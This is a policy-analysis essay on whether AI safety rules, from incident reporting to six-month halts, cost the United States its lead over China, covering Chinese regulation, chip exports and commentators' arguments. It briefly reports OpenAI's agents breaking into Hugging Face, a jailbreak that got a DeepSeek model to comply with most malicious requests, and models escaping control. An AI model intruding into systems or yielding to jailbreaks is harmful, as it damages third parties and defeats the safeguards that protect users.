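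The case is weaker evidence than it looks, because Moonshot could have trained Kimi K3 on answers it collected before the defences improved, and nobody outside the companies knows how well the defences work. Moonshot denies that it distilled the model and credits its own innovations in architecture, but a developer can train a new architecture on another model's answers. Even so, the case makes it unlikely that Chinese progress would stop soon after American models became harder to copy.

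Companies also learn methods from rivals' papers, documents about new models, conversations with the models and researchers they hire away, according to an older post by the AI Futures Project. Chinese laboratories publish many of their methods, so an American company that halted for six months could use whatever Chinese researchers had published in the meantime. It would then recover some of its lead after restarting, which the formula leaves out.

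Chips are different because an American halt doesn't take any away from China, but China's smaller share helps explain why it would be slower on its own. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. If research speed rises with the square root of compute, as in Gan's model, a country with about a seventh of the leader's compute works at about 37% of the leader's pace. This is close to the lower end of the range from one third to two thirds.

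The square-root rule's agreement with the AI Futures Project's estimate may be partly luck. No laboratory uses all of its country's chips, and the Chinese share leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their main models on American chips in Southeast Asia. Still, the rule doesn't rely on any judgment about how long China would take to catch up.

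### Why China might go faster alone

Beijing could respond to an American halt by pooling China's chips. In its older post, the AI Futures Project imagines China putting a tenth of the world's AI computing power into a single national project, while the leading American company has 15% to 20%. Under the square-root rule, the Chinese project would work at 71% to 82% of the American company's pace, so a month's halt would shorten the American lead by 21 to 24 days. The group expected the pooling to begin in 2026 even without a halt, but a halt would give Beijing a stronger reason to do it, since catching up would be easier.

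Losing a source of help can also push developers to replace it. Chan argues that American export controls slowed Chinese AI in the short term but made China hurry to build its own chip industry. Domestic companies had 41% of the Chinese AI chip market in 2025, up from at most about 10% before 2023. Chinese chipmakers hope to raise their output of advanced wafers, the silicon discs that chips are cut from, from 20,000 a year to 100,000 within one or two years. Similarly, a laboratory that could no longer distill new American models might build its own data systems, which would slow it at first but leave it less dependent on the United States.

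If American laboratories bought fewer chips during a halt, American suppliers could sell more to data centres in other countries, which could rent them to Chinese companies unless export controls prevented it. As Chinese models improved, they could also replace the American models that Chinese laboratories now use for research.

But the last part of the catch-up could be the hardest. A follower knows a result is possible once someone else has achieved it, and can often see roughly how they did it. As it approaches the frontier, it has to choose its own experiments, and more of them will fail. Anthropic argues that a shortage of compute also slows the search for better methods.

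A halt could even lengthen the lead if American companies used the time to protect their models. The AI Futures Project thinks the companies' security can't withstand an attack by a foreign government. If they built a superhuman system tomorrow, China might steal it almost at once, and a six-month research lead would be worth very little. This argument holds only if companies improve their security much faster than they improve their models. A halt during which they only served customers would not lengthen the lead.

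Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, doubts that a few months at the frontier matter so much. In ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, he argues that technologies such as electricity took decades to change economies and armies. He also says that China adopts new technology more slowly than people assume, and that cloud computing is about half as common among Chinese businesses as among American ones. If AI spreads in the same way, losing 15 days of lead would make little difference to national power, though it could matter more if AI soon speeds up its own development and spreads much faster. Ding considers that possibility but expects organisations to take time to change even then.

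### The rules Chinese developers already face

Chinese developers have had to clear their public AI services with the government since 2023, although Sacks and Johnson both speak as though regulation would restrain only one side. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect on 15 August of that year. They apply an extra requirement to services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which include most chatbots. Providers of these services must carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. In practice, companies wait for the regulator to accept the filing before they open the service to the public, so the system works much like release approval.

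A technical document from February 2024 requires providers to have at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, including threats to state power, discrimination and false information. At least 90% of the sampled answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a set it should answer.

These tests deal mainly with what a model says to the public and much less with the dangers that American safety laws address. Anthropic cites a finding that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results as of last year. It also cites an American government test that used a common trick to get around models' safeguards. A DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. Chinese developers therefore bear some of the burden of release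 approval without the same protection.

The 2023 measures exempt companies and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China. A laboratory can therefore train a model, use it for research and start on its successor while the regulator is still considering the filing. The rules affect training indirectly, because providers must use lawful data. Under the technical document, they should reject a source if more than 5% of a sample from it is illegal or harmful. This screening takes staff time and may remove some useful material.

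Baidu, the Chinese search company, waited more than five months to launch its chatbot, Ernie Bot, to the general public. It presented the chatbot in March 2023 and let some people try it by invitation, but opened it to everyone only on 31 August, after the regulator had cleared it. The wait clearly did not stop research, since Baidu announced a better model, Ernie 3.5, in June and Ernie 4.0 in October. The wait also began before the measures were in force, so a company that filed later might have waited less.

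In July 2024 the Financial Times reported that a company in Hangzhou had failed its first review without a clear explanation and passed its second, in a process that took months. Neither case shows how much later a Chinese laboratory reached a given capability. They suggest that reviews delayed releases by more than the 30 days in Trump's voluntary framework, and delayed frontier research much less, if at all.

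China's pre-release reviews also affect estimates of the American lead. If a finished Chinese model waits 30 days for approval, the gap between public models grows by 30 days, while the gap between the laboratories stays the same. Companies can avoid some of the wait by releasing a model abroad first, so it is hard to know how much to adjust the estimates.

Later rules have added duties without changing this pattern much. Since September 2025, services have had to label AI-generated text, images, sound and video, both visibly and in the files' metadata. In amendments to the Cybersecurity Law that took effect in January 2026, the government promises support for AI research and computing infrastructure, along with better ethical rules and risk monitoring. An older regulation, which requires providers of network products to report security flaws to the government, may apply inside a laboratory.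 Ding thinks it might cover flaws that a powerful Chinese model discovers, though he says it is unclear from the text who counts as a provider.

On 3 November 2026, China's economic planning agency said that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026) on the Chinese news site ifeng. These standards could include training and internal use, which the 2023 measures do not cover. They would delay Chinese research directly and offset part of any American delay if they made laboratories wait before a training run, but would have little effect on the lead at the frontier if they applied only to finished services.

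## Does the China argument confuse cheap measures with costly ones?

American officials, companies and campaign groups have used the China argument against both halts that would shorten the US lead by months and reporting duties that would take hours. Whether they confused the two depends on which measure each speaker opposed, and on whether rules that require little paperwork burden developers in other ways.

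### The argument, premise by premise

In full, the argument runs as follows:

1. The measure delays American developers at the frontier.
2. It does not delay Chinese developers by as much.
3. The American lead therefore shrinks by enough to matter.
4. The smaller lead does more harm than the measure would prevent.
5. So the United States should reject the measure.

One possible law would make American companies halt frontier development for six months while Chinese companies carry on. Another would require American developers to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours.

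The first premise holds for both laws, but the halt delays American developers by up to six months, while the reporting duty delays them by about two hours, based on the highest estimate for a similar federal rule.

The second premise also holds, since neither law binds Chinese companies. They would still slow down, however, because they learn from American models. *AI regulation could boost US security and slow China, analysis says* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) summarises an analysis that compares the United States to a speedboat pulling a water skier. If Chinese developers can keep up a third to two thirds of their normal pace without American progress to learn from, the halt shortens the American lead by two to four months, and the reporting duty shortens it by 40 to 80 minutes.

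A loss of two to four months is serious if the lead is only six to nine months, as Sacks estimates. The argument against the reporting duty fails at the third premise because a loss of 80 minutes is not serious. Nobody could detect a loss that small, since published estimates of the lead differ by months.

The argument against the halt depends entirely on the fourth premise, which requires a judgment about what the lead is worth and how much danger the halt would remove. Someone who expects a catastrophe without more safety research may accept losing three months of lead, while someone who thinks the danger is remote will not. If every day of lead is worth the same, the halt has to prevent about 2,200 times as much harm as the reporting duty to be equally worthwhile. If the duty also slowed research by 1% through internal friction, a year of it would delay developers by almost four days,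 and the ratio would fall to about 50.

A day of lead may be worth far more if the first country to build AI as capable as the best humans could dominate every other country. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) models this view as a game between two countries. A country scores 4 if it races alone, 3 if both hold back, 2 if both race and 0 if it holds back alone. With these scores, each country does better by racing, whatever the other does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that racing also makes catastrophes more likely, including for the winner, and that holding back can persuade a rival to do the same.

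In the game, a country can only race or hold back. A country that requires incident reports but otherwise develops AI as fast as it can is still racing, so accepting the game's scores is no reason to oppose the reporting requirement.

### What the speakers were opposing

New York's RAISE Act is the clearest case of a mismatch between the China argument and the measure. In November 2025 the bill was waiting for Governor Hochul's signature. It required the largest developers to publish safety protocols and disclose serious incidents. It also barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but it set no waiting period and did not restrict training.

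Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million, opposed the bill and campaigned against one of its sponsors, Alex Bores, who was running for Congress. The fund's backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. At its launch, the fund promised to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority" (Fortune, 2025). Its leaders said laws like the bill would "slow American progress and open the door for China" (Newsio, *AI industry-backed super PAC targets New York Democrat*, 2025), but they did not estimate the delay.

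California's SB 1047, the 2024 forerunner of SB 53, is a harder case because it was stricter and changed in the legislature. Under the early version described in Andreessen Horowitz's interview *SB 1047 What You Need to Know With Anjney Midha*, developers had to certify before training that a model would not have "hazardous capabilities". Misrepresenting a model's capabilities to the new regulator could have meant jail for perjury. Developers can't test a model before it exists, so a strict regulator could have used this duty to hold up training runs for months. The investor Khosla (2024) warned of "ceding technological leadership to China", which would develop AI without such constraints. His warning was reasonable if the early version is read strictly.

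Other opponents of SB 1047 made a different argument about China or didn't mention it. OpenAI (2024) told the bill's author, Scott Wiener, that federal rules would help the United States keep its advantage over China, and objected to California making its own. Wiener replied that the company had not criticised "a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked Governor Newsom to veto the bill, citing small businesses and open-source software but not China. Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

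OpenAI returned to the argument in August 2025, while California's legislature was considering SB 53. Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, wrote to Newsom that Chinese companies would benefit from rules that "burden their US competitors with inconsistent standards", as PYMNTS reports. He wanted California to treat companies as compliant if they followed federal or international frameworks. *The Safe Harbor Trap*, an essay critical of the letter, argues that this request was aimed at SB 53 and similar bills. Lehane objected to inconsistency between states, which is little evidence of how burdensome it would be to publish one safety framework.

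Efforts to stop states from regulating AI went further, because they covered state laws regardless of how much those laws would slow AI progress. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. Supporters warned that without it the United States would lose to China, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. That December, Trump signed an executive order that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and described AI as a race with foreign adversaries. Its example of a harmful law was Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, which governs how businesses use AI to make decisions about people.

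A month earlier, Scott Alexander had used the same Colorado law in Astral Codex Ten as an example of a damaging AI rule. The law requires schools, hospitals and businesses that use AI for decisions to assess its effects every year, notify the people concerned and let them appeal. He argues that this could discourage thousands of small organisations from adopting AI at all, and that China hopes to win by adopting it faster. The China argument therefore has some force against the Colorado law, but because it is about adoption, it does not apply to a law about frontier laboratories.

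Trump even used the argument against a voluntary measure. In May 2026 he called off the signing of his own order on reviewing new models about three hours before the ceremony. Lawfare quotes him as saying that he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead". The order did not make federal approval mandatory, according to Insurance Journal's *Trump Postpones Signing AI Security Order Over Parts He Disliked* (2026). Companies could have declined the review without losing any time, or accepted it and continued their research. His worry looks more reasonable given that officials came close to requiring approval in June without any law.

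In a television discussion of AI regulation in June, Sacks said the United States could lose the race "if you try to have an FDA for AI," because "every month counts" (quoted by Moriarty). The FDA, the American drug regulator, must approve a drug before anyone can sell it. A similar system for AI could delay releases by months or years, so Sacks was not confusing a measure that causes little delay with one that causes a lot, although delaying releases does not necessarily delay research.

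In September, Trump and Johnson were likewise responding to calls for a real slowdown, which Amodei, Altman and Musk had just made. Johnson rejected an "emergency moratorium". But Amodei's plan also included steps that would slow progress less, such as giving outside evaluators access to AI companies. *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Trump blamed the warnings on "negative forces" who were "bringing up things that won't happen". *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) adds that he thought winning would itself help to deal with the risks. He didn't say which of Amodei's steps would make the US lose the lead.

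Sacks responded to Amodei that companies could slow down voluntarily if they thought it right. That is hard to reconcile with the China argument, because a voluntary six-month halt would give China as much time as a compulsory one. If Sacks would accept a voluntary halt, his objection to a compulsory one must rest partly on something other than China, such as his suspicion, which Garekar reports, that established companies want rules that keep out new rivals.

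Many statements of the China argument don't identify a specific measure. When Senator Ted Cruz announced a hearing on AI competition in 2025, he said the way to beat China was to innovate faster, "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". The EU's AI Act contains both paperwork duties and heavier testing duties, and it is unclear which he had in mind.

### Sorting rules by what they slow

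Zach Stein-Perlman, an AI policy researcher, argued in 2023 that the fear of slowing the United States relative to China applies only to rules that slow American progress, such as strong regulation of large training runs. The government could clarify companies' liability and help them report incidents without slowing them. Other rules, such as limits on publishing research or sharing model weights, could slow foreign developers more than American ones. He also saw a risk that companies would move abroad to escape strict rules, though he thought this very unlikely.

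Stein-Perlman accepted the China argument against measures that would slow AI progress a lot. He guessed that the government should avoid slowing the leading laboratories much, unless foreign laboratories turned out to be further behind than he believed or American ones less safe. His sorting of measures by how much they slow progress works well for incident reports but less well for liability, since a liability rule can delay a company by half a day or, if it requires insurance that nobody sells, stop it altogether.

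In *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, published in October 2025, Amodei (2025) defended SB 53 in similar terms. He pointed out that the law exempts smaller companies, and argued that the real danger to the American lead is the sale of advanced chips to China, not "a single state law that only applies to the largest companies". But the companies the law covers are the ones at the frontier, so the exemption can't show that the law leaves the lead intact. The small number of hours that compliance takes is better evidence that it does.

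In *AI Regulation and the China Question*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2026) sorts rules by the harm they prevent. His first example is air pollution. Americans don't wait for China to pass a Clean Air Act before they limit smoke from their own power plants, because the smoke harms Americans whatever China does. AI companies likewise must already obey the laws on fraud, libel and trespass, and nobody proposes to suspend those laws until China adopts them. Sunstein imagines an AI commission that would build on such laws, for example by protecting property or computer security.

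Sunstein thinks the China argument fails even for climate change, where the harm depends on every country's emissions. American cuts prevent some of the damage to Americans, clean the local air and may encourage other countries to act. A limit on dangerous AI could help in the same way if the danger came partly from American laboratories, as it did when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

But a rule against a domestic harm can still slow AI progress a lot. If Sunstein's commission banned every model that could find serious software flaws, it would protect American networks but also stop much frontier AI development. Sunstein recognises this, and supports the commission only if it addresses serious domestic risks, doesn't stifle desirable innovation and doesn't endanger American interests. He also warns that a rule meant to prevent cyberattacks might hold back AI that would help defend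 against them. Judging whether a rule meets these conditions requires knowing how much it would slow development.

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, disputes the China argument as a whole. He says it rests on three assumptions: that a burst of speed produces a lasting lead, that safety rules cause serious delay, and that reaching the frontier first makes a country safer even without safeguards.

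To argue that a lead would not last, he cites a ranking of chatbots by user preference, in which the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. If leads vanish within months, he argues, a country that gives up safeguards to gain one accepts risks that outlast the benefit. However, the United States still led by months on most measures in late 2026. Fast copying may keep the lead short without ending it, and a short lead can still matter if AI is about to become decisive.

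Abiri's evidence on delay is weaker. In a British scheme that let financial firms test products under a regulator's supervision, authorisation took 40% less time than usual. The FDA's median review time fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress began reforming the process in 1992. Both cases compare an improved approval process with a slower one, so they don't show that companies move as fast with an approval process as without one.

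Abiri also groups licensing, testing and disclosure together in describing the rules his opponents want to remove. He concludes that how a government regulates matters far more than whether it does. That supports assessing these rules separately, because a licence can hold back a finished model and a disclosure duty usually can't.

### The comparison with chip exports

Alexander's strongest evidence that opponents of safety rules have their priorities wrong concerns chip exports. He cites IFP's projections of how much AI computing power the United States and China would each add in 2026. If China could neither buy nor smuggle advanced American chips, the United States would add 31 times as much as China. Smuggling at the usual rate would reduce that ratio to 10, and legal sales of advanced chips could reduce it to about 2.

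If compute grows fourfold a year, the formula used for monetary costs equates a fall from a tenfold advantage to a twofold one with losing about 14 months of lead. It equates the 2% that Alexander allows for safety rules with losing 5 days, so the chip sales would reduce the lead by about 80 times as much. Both figures are probably too high because the formula overstates the lead that a tenfold advantage gives, but the ratio between them is more reliable. The projections also cover chips added in one year, so each country's total would change more slowly.

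Alexander criticizes people who oppose safety rules because of China but support chip sales to China. He names Sacks, citing a New York Times report that Sacks disliked an earlier rule controlling chip sales worldwide. Supporters of sales reply that China will develop its own chips faster if it can't buy American ones. Alexander thinks China will do so anyway, because it wants to be self-sufficient, and will use the American chips in the meantime. Chinese chipmakers have grown since the export controls began, which is some evidence for the supporters' view, but it doesn't show that China would have stopped developing chips if sales had continued.

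Showing that Sacks is inconsistent doesn't prove that safety rules cause little delay. A senator who opposes both chip sales and a pause is consistent, and can point out that losing five days is still a loss even if another policy would lose 14 months. The comparison is more useful for helping people who care about the lead decide where to focus their effort.

Alexander adds that some safety rules could lengthen the lead. SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they protect unreleased models from theft, and tags that report a chip's location would make smuggling harder. If such a rule delayed the theft of one important model by a month, it would save far more time than the paperwork took. Nobody has shown that SB 53 has had this effect, and a developer can publish a security policy without having good security.

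### How a cheap rule could still cost the lead

Opponents of a reporting duty may worry less about the duty than about the rules that could follow it. Alexander suspects that some want to stop the safety movement before it gains real power. Their fear has some basis, since Illinois soon required the audits that California had dropped. Nair (2026) reports that OpenAI endorsed four more California bills on 9 September 2026, including one for independent risk assessments.

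If this objection is right, a reporting law could cause more delay by making a later halt more likely than it does through paperwork. If passing the law raised the chance of a six-month halt by five percentage points, the expected delay would be nine days, over a hundred times the two-hour delay from the reports themselves. But a reporting law might also make a halt less likely. Alexander argues that governments overreact after disasters, as they did with aviation after the attacks of 11 September 2001, so a rule that prevents a disaster may also prevent a harsher law. If the reporting law lowered the chance of a halt by five points, it would reduce the expected delay by nine days.

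Nobody has measured either effect, and the evidence is mixed. SB 53 was milder than the bill Newsom had vetoed a year earlier, and New York softened the RAISE Act to resemble SB 53. OpenAI's endorsements suggest that a frontier company doesn't see outside assessments as a threat to its lead, though OpenAI also had a reputation to repair. A legislator who fears a halt can vote for incident reports now and against a halt later. The fear that mild rules will grow into stricter ones is a stronger reason to oppose laws that let an agency add approval requirements on its own.

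Small costs can also add up across many rules, even if no single rule grows. OpenAI (2025) warned that some of the 1,000 AI bills then before state legislatures "could slow innovation without improving safety". The Heritage Foundation's *Sam Altman & Jensen Huang Visit Washington, D.C. at Our AI Moment* refers to thousands of bills. Abiri himself cites an expensive precedent, the Dodd-Frank Act, which reformed American banking after the 2008 financial crisis. It raised banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year, and some small banks stopped offering mortgages.

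Reporting duties alone are unlikely to add up to a long delay for frontier developers. If each law delayed them by two hours, it would take about 360 laws to delay them by a month. Many state AI bills concern other matters, such as deepfakes or hiring, and would mostly affect businesses that use AI. The total delay could grow much faster if the laws conflicted or added to the friction that worries Krishnan. OpenAI and Amodei both say they want a single federal standard. The objection therefore supports replacing state laws with a federal law, but not removing them without a federal replacement, as the ten-year moratorium would have done.

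Others reply that even a tiny delay matters when the race is close. Representative Brian Mast argued in June 2026 that a lead of six days is worth having, because the United States could use a new model to find and repair its security holes before China could exploit them (quoted in a news report republished by Senator Banks's office, 2026).

We can use an invented example to estimate how much six days would matter. Suppose the first country to reach some level of capability gains a decisive advantage. Suppose also that, without any new rule, the result could be anything from China arriving six months ahead of the United States to the United States arriving 12 months ahead of China, with every gap in that range equally likely. Each day the United States loses would then raise China's chance of winning by about 0.2 percentage points.

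| Lead lost | Example | Added chance that China arrives first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | Incident reports | 0.008 percentage points |
| 6 days | Mast's example | 1.1 percentage points |
| 3 months | Six-month halt by the United States alone | 17 percentage points |

Mast is right that six days could matter, since a 1% chance of losing such a race is serious. But the same reasoning makes the halt look about 2,200 times as harmful as the reports, which gives legislators more reason to distinguish between them. His example also supports some kinds of testing, because the government and network defenders could use the time to look for security holes if they got a model 30 days before the public.

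Investors may react to a rule before it costs anything. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, said that SB 1047 put reasonable measures inside a "chillingly vague enforcement regime" that endangered American leadership (quoted in Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*). If vague rules led investors to cut a developer's compute budget by 10%, the frontier delay would be about 28 days, much longer than the delay any reporting duty causes directly.

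Whether this happens depends on how the rule is written. Companies can easily understand a duty to report listed incidents within 72 hours, but they have to guess how a court will interpret a duty to prevent "unreasonable" risk. Having no law creates uncertainty too, as Anthropic found when the government took Fable 5 off the market under export-control powers. Abiri argues that investors prefer clear rules, citing a survey on digital assets such as cryptocurrencies in which 57% of institutional investors called regulatory clarity the main driver of growth. That is weak evidence about investment in AI laboratories.

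### Whether cheap rules buy enough safety

A measure that barely slows AI progress may also achieve almost nothing. Stein-Perlman noted in 2023 that a rule requiring what the leading laboratories already do won't slow them or make them much safer. He still saw some benefit in making less careful companies catch up and in keeping the leaders from becoming much worse.

Matt Reardon made a stronger version of the objection in a comment on Sunstein's essay. He agreed that some AI rules are worthwhile whatever China does, but he thought the current debate was mostly about rules strong enough to make people feel "very secure against existential risks", meaning risks to humanity's survival. He wrote that those rules would directly restrict dual-use work that is central to AI development and could also decide who wins. He considered Sunstein's comparison with pollution misleading because a country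 can weigh the costs and benefits of slightly less smoke, whereas AI may have a threshold beyond which one side wins everything, along with a small chance that everyone loses.

Reardon is largely right about the strongest measures. An incident report can't stop a laboratory from training a model that escapes its control. Officials can learn of a smaller failure from one, but only if the law covers that failure, and SB 53 didn't cover the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. If nobody knows how to make a much more capable model safe, the only sure way to avoid the danger is not to build it yet. Anyone who wants that degree of security has to answer the China argument directly, by trying to get China to stop as well, showing that the American lead is long enough to allow a pause, or arguing that the danger is worse than losing the lead.

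His objection doesn't make the China argument work against rules that cause little delay. A legislator who votes against incident reports because they achieve little is making a claim about their benefits, which doesn't depend on the size of the lead over China. Even a very small benefit would also justify losing an hour of that lead. Reports of near misses could help the government decide whether a measure that causes a long delay is necessary, and avoid one that isn't. If reports collected over two years gave Congress enough information to replace a general six-month halt with a two-month halt in one dangerous kind of research, they would save American developers at least four months.

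Some measures fall between these extremes. Testing before internal use could reveal a dangerous ability before thousands of agents have it, with a delay of days or weeks. Better security could keep a hostile government from getting a stolen model and also protect the lead. Reardon's dilemma is much harder for people who want near certainty than for those who would accept a modest reduction in risk. Many harms that matter, such as an attack on hospitals, would not threaten humanity's survival.

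### Costly measures presented as cheap

Supporters of safety rules can make the opposite mistake. In July 2024 Wiener called SB 1047 a "light touch, basic safety bill" (Fortune, 2024). That was a fair description of its requirement to write a safety plan, but not of the duty to certify, before training, what a model would be unable to do. The Nation (2024) defended the bill against critics who claimed it would jail founders for innocent paperwork mistakes and cede the lead to China. The critics exaggerated, but calling the bill "light touch" hid the fact that its burden depended heavily on how strictly a regulator would interpret the certification.

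Alexander's estimate of 1–2% can mislead in the same way if people apply it to measures he didn't count. He wrote in November 2025 that the safety movement's concrete demands were too small to affect the race much, and that most people who discussed a pause wanted China to pause too. He conceded that stronger rules might one day slow American AI substantially. Within a year, Sanders and Casar had introduced a bill to pause advanced AI development in the United States, and the AI Futures Project had called for an immediate American halt before any agreement with China. His estimate still applies to laws like SB 53, but it doesn't cover these proposals.

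The word "pacing" carries a similar risk, since it can describe a 14-day wait or a rule that leaves 5% of a company's chips for making models more capable. "Testing" does too, since it can mean a report published on launch day or a regulator's veto. Abiri writes that well-designed regulation can deliver both safety and innovation, and he may be right about disclosure. But a six-month halt delays someone however it is designed, and its supporters should argue that it is worth the delay.

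Amodei's position has changed with the measure. In 2023 he told Congress that a pause in American development would only "hand over its power" to adversaries (quoted by Abiri). In 2025 he rejected the China argument against SB 53, and in September 2026 he called for companies to improve their models more slowly. These positions are compatible, because a unilateral pause, a disclosure law and a coordinated slowdown would set the United States back by very different amounts. But the second step of his 2026 plan could slow American companies before China had agreed to anything, so he can't defend it as he defended SB 53 and has to show that the United States can tolerate the delay.
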